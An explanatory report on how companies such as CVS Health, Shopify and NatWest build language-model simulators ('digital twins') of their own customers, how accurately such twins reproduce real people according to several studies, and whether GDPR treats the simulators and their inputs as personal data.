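# Consent and rights when companies build behavioural simulators of their own users

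## How companies build simulators of their own users

A behavioural simulator is a model that predicts or acts out how particular people, or a known group, would respond to situations they have not yet faced. Companies build simulators of their own customers to test products, messages and prices before real customers see them. Most of the recent ones run on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026) describes how CVS Health, an American pharmacy company, asked "agentic twins" of real people how to get patients to take their medicine. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, sends simulated shoppers through a redesigned shop so that the merchant can see whether they buy more.

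The industry terms "digital twin", "agentic twin", "synthetic customer" and "AI persona" overlap, and they blur a difference that matters to the people being copied. A *customer twin* is a simulation of one identifiable customer, built from that person's own records. A *population model* is a single model, trained on many customers' records, that can imitate any of them when given that person's details. A *segment persona* is a simulated customer who represents a group, such as families who shop once a week on a tight budget, rather than any one person. In practice the kinds mix. If staff feed one customer's history into a population model, they are using a twin of that customer, even if the product goes by another name.

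Companies predicted their customers' behaviour long before they built simulators of them. A recommender ranks products by how likely a customer is to want them. A credit score reduces a borrower's history to one number about repayment. In both cases, engineers decide what the system will predict when they build it, and the output always has the same form. Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Large Behavior Model*, write that a retailer normally needs separate models for recommendations, promotions and demand, and that recommenders, however well they rank products, cannot play the part of a customer or reason in words.

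Companies can ask a simulator open-ended questions. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that clients of Simile, the start-up behind CVS Health's twins, can "ask infinite questions of their AI people". Staff can also simulate events that never happened, such as a furious phone call from a customer who was calm when she called last March. A recommender may put nappies at the top of a shopper's page, but an employee with a simulator could ask why she changed brands, how large a price rise she would accept, or how she votes. The simulator would give a fluent reply to each question, whether or not her records support it.

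### An invented grocery chain

A grocery chain might have 300,000 loyalty-card members, most in the European Union and some in the United States. Each time a member scans the card, the till logs the date, shop, items, prices and any coupons. The chain also keeps members' clicks in its app and their messages to customer service. These records are its *source data* for building a simulator.

The chain wants to use simulated members in three ways. It is about to launch a chatbot for refunds and complaints and wants to test it on them first. It also wants to know which wording works in its weekly offers. Finally, it is considering price changes, perhaps with different discounts for different members, and wants to see the reaction before making them. A bad result in the price test can affect what members pay, whereas a bad result in the chatbot test takes up some of the chain's engineering time.

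*Developing a digital twin of a retail loyalty scheme*, from the British research centre CDRC, describes a real attempt to simulate a retailer's customers. The researchers worked with the retailer's analysts to build a proof of concept in which separate customer agents, each with a purchasing model, shop under changed rules. It is meant to show the retailer what might happen if it included certain products in its scheme.

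Loyalty data is an imprecise record of individual customers. Retailers guess income from postcodes and household size from the contents of baskets, as a columnist for Food Trade News (2026) complains, and outside data brokers fill the gaps with more assumptions. The columnist also admits to using cards belonging to a wife, parents, in-laws, a boss and a poker buddy. So the record behind one of the chain's 300,000 cards may describe a couple, a family or a circle of friends, and a twin built from it will present their combined habits as one customer's.

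Four terms will recur, and the chain's records illustrate each.

- *Personal data*, in European law, is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A card number with no name beside it still qualifies if the chain can look up the name.
- An *inference* is a statement about a person that a model derived and the person did not supply. "Probably has a baby" is an inference; the purchase of nappies is a fact.
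- *Profiling*, again in European law, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences or behaviour.
- A *legal ground* is one of the six reasons for which European law allows anyone to process personal data. The two that a retailer will think of first are consent and legitimate interests, meaning a real need of the business that the person's own interests do not outweigh.

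Simulators produce inferences in bulk, and these can reveal things about the real person. In IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology*, Ricardo Mayerhofer, co-founder of a digital-twin company, raises the possibility that a firm might learn a real customer's plans or weaknesses by questioning the copy.

### Giving a language model one customer's record

The quickest way for a company to make a customer twin, without any training, is to paste one customer's record into the instructions of an existing language model and tell the model to behave as that customer.

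Iglesias, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Chatbot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations*, did this at the research arm of the British bank NatWest, to test a chatbot that deals with bank customers. They write each reply of the twin as

*r* = *g*(*q*, *s*, *h*, *p*)

where *q* is what the chatbot has just asked and *g* is the language model with its instructions. The scaffold *s* contains the general task and some example phrases that keep the language natural. The history *h* holds the customer's past conversations, the details of the case and the transactions. The last term, *p*, is an optional change of mood: angry, anxious, confused. By holding *h* still and changing *p*, the bank can take a real dispute over a real payment and replay it with a customer who panics.

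To test whether the twins resembled the customers they were based on, the team took 600 anonymised transcripts, gave the twin the chatbot's side of each and compared its replies with what the customer had written. The replies were close in meaning (0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) but shared few words (0.19 on a similar scale). On another 750 transcripts, the twins' omissions, errors and inventions caused 24 wrong classifications of the customer's case, or 3.2%. That rate counts only mistakes that changed the outcome, and a second language model did the judging. It suggests the twins are good enough to test a chatbot, which requires less accuracy than closely resembling a customer.

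The twins were also too polite. Real people with a complaint scored higher on neuroticism than their twins, and the researchers had to add anger manually. They then tested the chatbot on customers of varying mood, age, gender, nationality and command of English. It stayed accurate across the groups and struggled only with confused customers, who gave it too little information to reach a conclusion.

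With this method, the company stores the customer's original records, the prompts it assembles from them and the logs of the simulated conversations. The language model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, do not change. If the company rents the model from a supplier, the prompts also pass through the supplier's servers. The method produces conversations in a customer's manner about things that did not happen, along with scores for the chatbot. It best suits the grocery chain's chatbot test, where the company can take a member's old complaint about a missing delivery and have an angrier simulated version of the member make it again.

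### Training one model on many customers' purchases

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, and a general-purpose model isn't specifically trained to predict what people buy. Companies can instead train a population model on the till records themselves. Modecrua and colleagues, who work at the AI company Amity, published a detailed method for doing this in July 2026 under the name Large Behavior Model. Their main training set covers 159,667 transactions by 1,500 customers of a grocery retailer with a catalogue of 38,516 products. Each line of the data gives a masked customer number, a time, a product, a quantity, a price and any discount.

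Training has three stages. The team first turns the purchase histories into sentences and continues training a small open language model on them, which gives it most of its general knowledge of shopping. They then train it on single decisions posed as yes-or-no questions, where the answer is "yes" for real purchases and "no" for plausible decoys. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for each correct answer, which pushes it to rely more on the evidence about the particular customer and less on stereotypes.

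Software condenses a customer's past purchases into a "Shopping-DNA" profile, which is added to the prompt with a few similar products from the catalogue when the model is asked a question. The profile covers life stage, price sensitivity, favourite categories, repeat purchases, time of day, response to promotions, and demographic details where the retailer has them. The design follows the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula *B* = *f*(*P*, *E*), which means that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment. An adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, tunes the model to the customer's segment, such as a life stage.

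A customer's data therefore sit in up to three places. The retailer keeps the transaction log and the profile, which consists largely of inferences, and training has altered the model's weights using everyone's purchases together. The paper argues that a customer's identity is in the prompt, not the weights, and that the model "represents a customer only to the resolution the prompt encodes". In its experiment, the model's accuracy was close to chance when the prompt contained no evidence about the customer, about 60% when it named similar products the customer had bought, and 95.9% when it included one plain line stating how similar the product was to past purchases. This is good evidence about what the model uses when it answers, but it does not settle what someone could extract from the weights. The team also trained adapters for single customers, which can outperform segment adapters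 for people with a long history, typically 80 to 300 examples. A company that did this would have a file of weights for each such person. The published experiments use segment adapters because the personal ones fail for customers with little or no history.

The reported fit is uneven, in a way that matters to the grocery chain:

| Test | Large Behavior Model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four tasks: accepting real purchases, rejecting decoys, completing a basket, responding to a promotion | 88.7% | 80.1% |
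| Telling a real shopping trip from a decoy | 68.9% | 81.2% |
| Answers of 414 new people in a public survey data set | 71.7% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which has since released stronger ones. The main test set consists of held-back baskets from the same 1,500 customers, so it mostly measures how well the model predicts people whose shopping it has already seen. In a trial with 662 customers, the adapters improved purchase predictions by 15.2 percentage points and predictions about promotions by only 2.7. The model also writes reviews and answers surveys in a customer's name, but nobody has checked those answers against the retailer's own customers. A chain therefore has some reason to trust such a model to predict whether a member will buy oat milk on Saturday, but little evidence that it can predict responses to discounts or answer the open questions that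 make simulators attractive.

A retailer can run the underlying model on its own machines because the model is small, so it doesn't have to send the records to an outside supplier.

### Recruiting a panel and adding company records

Both of these methods start from data that customers generated while doing something else. In the third method, a company, or a vendor on its behalf, recruits people who agree to answer questions, builds twins from their answers, and then corrects the twins using the company's own records.

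Simile's version grew out of research at Stanford. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults to speak with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviews covered topics from childhood to views on current affairs and produced transcripts of about 6,500 words each. Participants also filled in surveys. When a researcher asks a twin a question, software puts that person's transcript and survey answers into the prompt and instructs the model to imitate the person. This is the one-record method with far better source data. On a general social survey, the twins gave the participant's own answer 72.8% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. The team also trained an open model on other participants' answers, so part of the panel's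 data is in that model's weights too.

CVS Health has the largest deployment with a public account. According to its playbook, *The Flight Simulator for Management*, the simulator is based on 2.9 million "consented responses" from more than 400,000 participants across over 200 scenarios. Sri Narasimhan, an executive, told IT Brew that the responses came from AI-moderated interviews, which gathered demographic details and political affiliation. In Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'*, he adds diet and lifestyle. CVS Health then calibrates the agents with earlier survey responses, events from its customer database, contacts with support and the results of A/B tests (trials that show two versions to two groups of customers), all "subject to consent and governance". Participants' answers stay separate from a company's customer files if it adjusts only the totals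 to match known results, but adding a participant's own support calls to that participant's twin combines the two into one profile.

Sources disagree about how many twins there are. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, writes that CVS Health used 400,000 twins, and The Star gives the same figure. IT Brew, after interviewing Narasimhan, reports over 100,000 twins built on responses from more than 400,000 people. In its own documents, CVS Health uses the larger number for participants. The safest reading is therefore that 400,000 people answered and that there were over 100,000 twins at the time of the interview, with more planned.

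The 2.9 million responses from 400,000 people average about seven per person. If each response answers one question, the typical participant supplied far less information than was provided by the two-hour interviews behind the Stanford results, which CVS Health cites as the scientific basis of its programme.

The company uses the twins as a standing research panel. Describing the change from the researcher's side, Narasimhan told Fierce Healthcare, "I now have you with us the whole time". To study why patients stop taking medicine, the company's researchers had the simulated patients rank what matters to them, then questioned those who had stopped. Trust in the pharmacy came top, along with confidence that staff handle medicines correctly. For a pet-prescription service, the company did two or three months of concept testing in three days. It has let twins go through a service over simulated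 days and weeks, has begun to let them talk to each other, and plans to place them in simulated markets. It says the twins also let it explore subjects that are awkward to raise with patients directly, such as stopping treatment out of shame or fear. This is useful for research and may spare patients some distress, but it also means the company is seeking answers on subjects where a person might have declined to give one.

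The accuracy figures come from the companies. CVS Health reports up to 95% agreement with its own earlier findings in internal tests, and Narasimhan gives a range of 85% to 95%. Simile's head of product told The Star 85% to 99%, depending on the scenario and the population. CVS Health's venture arm has invested in Simile, so neither company is an impartial judge of the other. Matching existing findings is also easier than predicting new ones. Investors seem satisfied, as Simile announced $200 million of new funding at a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026. Simile charges partly by the number of agents a client simulates, which gives it a reason to favour large panels.

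With this method, the vendor typically holds the interview transcripts and answers, the company holds the customer files, and calibration combines some of each. Clients get survey percentages, rankings and first-person explanations. CVS Health calls its agents "privacy-preserving" and also advertises that each has a documented data lineage, so that staff can check what drives a result. That record is useful to an auditor, but it presumably also leads back to a participant.

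The grocery chain could recruit, say, 3,000 of its members, pay them for an interview and test its messages on their simulated twins. The other 297,000 members would have no twin, but the chain would still send them the message that did best in the test.

### Segment personas, and what banks are doing

A company that only wants to compare two designs may not need to simulate individual users. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Shopify simulates types of shopper instead. Software sorts visits to a shop into five clusters by their length, searches, product views and purchases. A language model then writes shopper profiles for each cluster, with scores for traits such as price sensitivity and interest in ethical goods. Hundreds of AI shoppers with these profiles browse the old and new versions of the shop in a live browser, and the system compares how often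 they add something to the cart. According to Retail TouchPoints' *2 New Ways Shopify is Helping Small Merchants Join the ‘RenAIssance’*, Shopify builds its personas from behaviour across the billions of purchases on its platform and then tunes them to the merchant's own customers. Shopify has opened the tool to all eligible merchants as a research preview.

For 20 shops that had changed their design, the simulated shoppers' behaviour changed in the same direction as human shoppers' behaviour 69% of the time, and the sizes of the changes correlated at 0.64. Without profiles, the agents got the direction right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. With profiles borrowed from similar shops, they got it right 62% of the time, but the correlation fell to 0.27. The correlation is more informative because, with only 20 shops, the gap between 69% and 62% amounts to one or two shops. These results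 suggest that a shop's own customer data improves the simulation, which would give merchants a reason to use it.

Shopify's personas are also closer to twins than the definitions imply. To write the profiles, its system picks the real visits closest to the centre of each cluster, one for each agent it needs, and summarises them buyer by buyer. A persona made this way may be meant to represent a group but get most of its traits from one or two shoppers.

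Much of what the press reports about banks belongs in this category or is not simulation. Wright (2026) reports in *Banks Send in the Clones* that U.S. Bank tests messages on synthetic audiences that represent segments such as wealthy households. The article also lists JPMorgan Chase, Monzo and Santander, but they work with synthetic data, meaning artificial records that copy the statistical patterns of real ones, and nobody interviews these records. It also mentions a live-testing scheme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator. PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026) lists the scheme's uses as payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection and identity checks, so the scheme is not evidence that banks simulate customers. There are fewer firmer cases: NatWest's chatbot tests; Brazil's Itaú, whose chief design officer endorses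 Simile's product on the company's website; and a bank's experiment with twins and about 330,000 customers, which Nordqvist (2026) reports in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*.

Wright says the banks' motives include speed and avoiding strict privacy law. The second motive assumes that data about a simulated customer is not anyone's personal data. Mudit Gupta, a consultant at EY, warns in the same article that even synthetic data can reveal sensitive facts when someone links it to other records. The assumption is even harder to defend for twins like NatWest's, because every prompt includes a real customer's conversations and transactions.

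## Testing how closely a simulator matches the people it copies

A simulator can harm the people it copies whether or not it is accurate. Suppose the grocery chain's twin of one member predicts that she would willingly pay more for nappies. If the prediction is wrong, she may lose a discount because of an opinion she never held. If it is right, the chain knows how much it can charge her, and she has gained no similar knowledge about the chain. Anyone judging a simulator therefore needs to know how accurate it is. Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because researchers and vendors measure different things.

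### Three ways to score a twin

*Individual accuracy* measures how far a twin's answers fall from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

The mean absolute deviation is the average gap between the two sets of answers, and the range is the largest gap the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 is off by 1, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, on that question.

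The formula can give a high score to a program that uses no information about the people it copies. If people's answers were spread evenly across that scale, a program that answered 4 every time would score about 0.71. An accuracy score therefore means little without such a program's score on the same questions for comparison. When the possible answers have no natural order, as with a choice of political party, researchers count exact matches instead, which is stricter.

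*Normalised accuracy* allows for people's inconsistency. Few people give all the same answers when they retake a survey two weeks later, so researchers divide the twin's score by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a twin matches 70% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the normalised score is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. The adjustment is fair because a model shouldn't be expected to predict answers that the person changes from one week to the next, but it also raises the score of a model that only guesses.

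*Correlation across people* shows whether a model can tell individuals apart. For each question, researchers check whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the twins' answers account for.

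*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this measure differs from accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics answers 3 for both, missing each by one point. A model that knows more about them might answer 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order.

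The grocery chain needs correct averages to choose one slogan for all its members. When it decides which members get a discount, it has to rank them, so the correlation matters most.

### What a two-hour interview adds

The best-known accuracy figure for twins, 85%, comes from the first version of the Stanford interview study by Park and colleagues. It is a normalised score on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a later version, in which twins built from the interview scored 83% on the same measure and twins that also had survey answers scored 86%. A model given only demographics scored 74%, so most of the headline figure does not depend on the interview.

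The latest version, from November 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reports plain percentages. Twins given both interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of participants' responses, compared with 60.4% for twins given only demographics. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%. Normalised by the participants' own 79.5% consistency, these figures become roughly 92%, 76% and 75%. The gain of 12.4 percentage points over demographics alone is large, and it is more informative than any of the normalised figures.

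The correlation between the personality scores of twins and participants also rose, from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for participants who took the same test twice. The interviews did not improve predictions in five economic games, which participants played for real payments. In these games, they decided, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.29 for twins with all the data. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The games were the closest the study came to testing how people spend, although sharing money with a stranger is very different from choosing a product.

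Participants and twins also took part in five psychology experiments, each comparing two versions of a situation, much as a company does when it tests two messages. The twins were good at showing which experiments had larger effects (a correlation of 0.92, though across only five experiments), but they exaggerated the size of those effects. The best-informed twins overstated them by a median factor of 4.9 and the demographic twins by 8.2. In one experiment, the humans showed no significant effect, but demographic twins and twins built from surveys showed significant effects in opposite directions. A chain that tests two slogans on twins may well learn which is better but badly overestimate the difference between them.

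Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They state that the design, data collection and first analyses were done before the company was founded, and the revisions afterwards. Itaú, the Brazilian bank that endorses Simile's product, helped fund the study.

### Nineteen studies in which personal data hardly helped

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, tested twins on a much wider range of tasks. They used a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In 2025 they invited the panel to 19 new studies, on subjects from misinformation to luxury goods, and 1,784 people took part. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance. They put each person's earlier answers in the twin's prompt and gave the twin the same new surveys. Science Advances has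 published the work, according to the Scimex news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

The table sets the results beside those of the Stanford team.

| What the model knew | Exact matches, General Social Survey | Accuracy, 19 new studies | Correlation across people, 19 new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, random answers | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% (most common answer every time) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
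| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Everything collected | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

In the new studies, the difference in accuracy between simulators given only demographics and those given 500 answers was small enough to be due to chance. The extra data did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, compared with 2% for demographics alone.

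The twins' averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The researchers calculate that this is about as accurate as estimating the average by asking ten people, which a company with 300,000 members could do in an afternoon.

To test whether the language model or the data limited the twins' correlation, the team trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers to each new question and tested it on the rest. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, a good result for the twins, which were given no answers to the new questions. But even after training on 650 people, the statistical model's correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 earlier answers apparently contain too little information about how people will respond to these questions for a better language model to improve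 the predictions much.

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted the people they copied. The first, *insufficient individuation*, means that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no personal data than to those of the people they copied. The second, *stereotyping*, means that the twins relied more on demographics than on the rest of their data. Scimex gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than as the particular woman it copies.

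*Representation bias* means that twins copy some groups better than others. *Ideological bias* means that the twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, and more comfort with technology, including algorithms that make hiring decisions. The last distortion, *hyper-rationality*, means that the twins' answers reflected too much knowledge and reasoning that was too good. The twins tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer, and they did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse product to a shelf makes a similar, better one more popular. Retailers consider such effects when they set prices and arrange shelves, so a price test on twins may miss the behaviour that the retailer wants to study.

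### Why the two results look so different

Some of the contrast between 85% and 0.197 comes from the scoring. The 85% is a normalised count of exact matches, while 0.197 measures only how well the twins' answers put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues also point out that the Stanford team originally calculated its correlations across all the questions for each participant. This produces much higher figures because almost any model can predict, with no information about a person, that they will agree more strongly that families matter than that taxes should double.

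But the scoring can't explain the whole difference, because both teams also compared their twins with a demographics-only version, and one found a gain of 12.4 points while the other found 0.2. The more likely explanation is how close the test questions were to what participants had already said. The Stanford interviews and the General Social Survey both cover work, religion, family and politics. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely matched an interview question. They estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one in ten of the questions they scored, and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, warn that some of the Stanford gain may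 reflect this overlap.

The Columbia studies asked about subjects that the earlier questions barely covered. The Stanford economic games fit the same explanation. A two-hour life story contains little about how someone splits money with a stranger, and it did not make the twins more accurate in those games. This suggests that personal data help most when the person has already revealed the answer or something close to it. The grocery chain can learn a lot from its records about who buys oat milk, but very little about who will lose patience with a chatbot.

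The language models differ too. The Columbia team mainly used GPT-4.1, from 2025, and saw little improvement with several others, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Companies now have stronger models. Park and colleagues repeated some of the Columbia tests on their own participants with Claude Opus 5.5. Their demographic twins again agreed more with a model given no personal data (75%) than with the person they copied (61%). Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed more with the person (73%) than with that model (64%). Better models and richer records can therefore overcome the first two distortions, at least on survey questions, but hyper-rationality in the games did not shrink at all.

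### Who is copied worst

In the Columbia studies, twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views were far from the centre or whose religious attendance was far from average. This is probably because such people are rarer in the text companies use to train language models, though the researchers offer this as a hypothesis.

Park and colleagues found that richer data reduced most of the gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between the most and least accurately simulated education groups was 6.9 points with demographics alone and 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. For political ideology, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The exception was religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. The evidence is weakest for people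 with the least schooling, because only 2.3% of the sample had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%.

A company usually has long records for some customers and short ones for others. Members of the grocery chain who pay in cash, shop elsewhere or joined last month would get twins built from little more than a postcode and an age. The Stanford team found the largest gaps under those conditions. If the chain then picks its offers by how well they do with the simulated membership, it will serve those members worst, and the overall accuracy score will barely reflect it.

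### Which records make better twins

Kinzinger and Hartmann used data closer to what a retailer has on file than the interviews and questionnaires behind these studies. Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households for decades and was not designed for building twins. They gave three small open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 participants, then tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the highest correlation was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure.

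Giving the models each person's full record instead of just demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation by about 0.22. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first three-quarters of the record. The models were also more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary of the person.

These results are encouraging for building twins from existing files, but the test was easier than Columbia's. The researchers picked the held-back questions at random from the same survey, so a twin asked about one aspect of a person's job or home had usually been given answers about others. They present the panel as a stand-in for loyalty data, but its participants answered questions about their health, income and family, while a till records only purchases. The results still raise a rights problem, because the held-back questions included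 health, income and migration, and a company could run models of this size on a single graphics processor. If a twin fills in such answers correctly, the company has inferred something the customer may have chosen not to tell it.

Companies that recruit a panel must instead decide how much to spend on the interviews. Deng and colleagues tested this with a North American building-products company. Homeowners spent about half an hour answering questions about windows and doors. Some spoke with an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, and others recorded answers to a fixed list. The researchers then built a twin of each person, showed both the person and the twin two of the company's real mailings and two commercials, and asked both to rank two sets of three marketing claims.

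People spoke to the AI interviewer for 8.1 minutes on average, against 4.3 minutes with the fixed questions, but their twins were no better. Accuracy on the mailings and commercials was 0.743 with the AI interviews and 0.742 with the fixed questions, compared with 0.731 and 0.726 using demographics alone. In the ranking task, the twins built with interviews put about 67% of the pairs of claims in the right order, compared with 63% to 66% using demographics alone and 50% for guessing. These small gains may not all come from the interviews, since the twins built with interviews also had the person's answers to questionnaires about traits such as price consciousness.

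The researchers found that the twins' explanations gave considered reasons where people had reacted quickly, especially to images and videos. Adding the person's response to one similar advertisement improved the predicted ratings. This fits the Stanford and Columbia finding that a small amount of closely related data improves predictions more than a long conversation about something else. Park and colleagues found that discarding a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A company that claims to need all its data about a customer should have to show how much the additional data improves accuracy.

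### A bank's experiment on real customers

All of these tests except the economic games compare a twin's answers with a person's. But a company that pays for twins mostly wants to know whether they improve its results. The strongest evidence on this comes from the bank experiment with about 330,000 customers, which researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman described in a September 2026 working paper. Nordqvist reports the details.

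The bank ran two trials, one offering credit cards and the other offering to transfer customers' payroll payments. Its existing models helped select the customers, and twins built from account and spending data helped choose how to present the offer. The researchers compared the results with those of the bank's usual messages. Credit card take-up rose by 6% and payroll transfers by 25%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of customers had previously moved their payroll, a 25% increase would bring the figure to 2.5%.

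The credit card result was marginally significant, so it could plausibly be chance. Customers in the twin group also received a wider variety of messages, and variety alone may have raised the response. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of using twins, the trial would have needed a third group that received equally varied messages chosen without twins. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors.

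The experiment is reasonable evidence that a marketing process that includes twins can beat a bank's old one, but it doesn't show whether the twins caused the improvement. Higher conversions also wouldn't show that the twins resembled the customers, because a system can learn that people with large grocery bills respond to cashback without reproducing anyone's reasoning. Some of the people who took a credit card because of a well-chosen message may have been better off without one, so higher conversions don't show that customers benefited either.

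### What a reviewer should ask for

Anyone reviewing the grocery chain's simulator, whether a regulator, an auditor or the chain's own staff, should start with a demographics-only baseline. The chain runs the same questions through the same model with only each person's age, region and household size, then reports that score alongside the full twins' score and the score for always giving the most common answer. For purchases, the twins have to beat a simple rule that people buy what they bought last month. Nobody can interpret the 85% to 99% that Simile quotes without the same comparison. If the full twins do no better than these baselines, the chain gains no accuracy by feeding the shopping histories of 300,000 people into a model.

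The test questions have to be new, because the language model may have read about old findings. In the Columbia studies, twins showed the well-known tendency to stick with a default option on a question from a famous experiment, but not on one the researchers invented. A reviewer can write the questions after the chain has built the twins, put them to a sample of consenting members, and withhold the members' answers from the vendor until the twins have responded. Venkat (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, calls the twins' record so far mixed and urges users to test them before each new use. The chain should therefore test its twins again before using them to study prices, even if they passed the chatbot test.

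The chain should report accuracy and correlation separately for low-income households, older members, people who write to customer service in a second language, and members with few purchases. Some groups answer less consistently than others, so surveying the same members again helps to show how much of a gap in the results comes from the model. The reviewer should also check whether the twins vary as much as the members do. If nearly all the twins are close to average, an unusual customer's objection will look rarer than it is.

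Finally, the reviewer should check the twins against results from real members. For the weekly offers, the chain can randomly assign members to messages chosen with or without twins, keep the variety of messages equal, and count complaints and returns as well as sales. For prices, it should record the twins' prediction, including the size of the effect, before running a small trial. An error by a factor of five, like the one in the Stanford experiments, could make a price rise that drives members away look harmless in simulation.

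## Deciding whether the simulator contains personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data. If the grocery chain's simulator contained none, the chain could run it without a legal ground, and members would have no right to see or correct anything in it. Companies therefore have an incentive to argue that a simulated customer does not represent any particular person.

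Some parts of a simulator may contain personal data while others do not. The till log is plainly about the members, but a finding that families on tight budgets prefer the shorter slogan may not be about anyone in particular. The chain should decide separately for its source data, the record it stores for each member, the model's weights and the simulated answers.

### What "relating to" and "identifiable" mean

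Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person can be identified. Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, excludes anonymous information. But anyone who claims that information is anonymous must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the company or by anybody else. This includes taking into account the cost and time required and the technology available.

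The EU Court of Justice explained what "relating to" means in its *Nowak* judgment of 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It reasoned that information includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments described Nowak's performance, were meant to judge his competence and could affect his career. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls this three-way test well established.

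The chain's note that a member "probably has a baby" is personal data for the same reasons. It describes her household, the chain wrote it to decide what to offer her, and it changes which coupons she gets. The note would still be about her if it were wrong because she had bought the nappies for a neighbour, just as an unfair comment from the examiner would still have been about Nowak.

### Removing names from purchase records

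The chain might try to take its till log outside the GDPR by *pseudonymising* it, which means replacing names and card numbers with random codes and keeping the key elsewhere. But shopping habits are distinctive enough to identify people without a name. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. A neighbour who had seen a member shopping four times could find her record in the coded log and see her other purchases.

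The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national privacy regulators agree on guidance, has noticed a similar problem with records of what people click on after a Google search. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, the board called such data highly unique but still accepted an anonymisation method backed by contracts.

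The chain may also want to send coded records to a vendor that never sees the key. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and given the coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Mondaq recounts that SRB could match the codes to people, but Deloitte could not. Several people complained that SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, agreed with them.

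The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. But it also held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal for every recipient (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). The same file can be personal data for the organisation with the key and anonymous for one with no realistic way to identify anybody. SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depended on SRB's own position when it collected the comments (circular to Greek insurers, published by Insurance World, 2025).

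The coded records therefore remain personal data in the grocery chain's hands, and the chain must tell members about the vendor. The vendor may be able to argue that the records are anonymous for it, but that depends on what else is in the file. Postcodes, exact till times and complaints signed with a name would all weaken the argument. In draft guidelines published in July 2026, the EDPB (2026) also tells organisations to assess anonymity separately for each party. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026).

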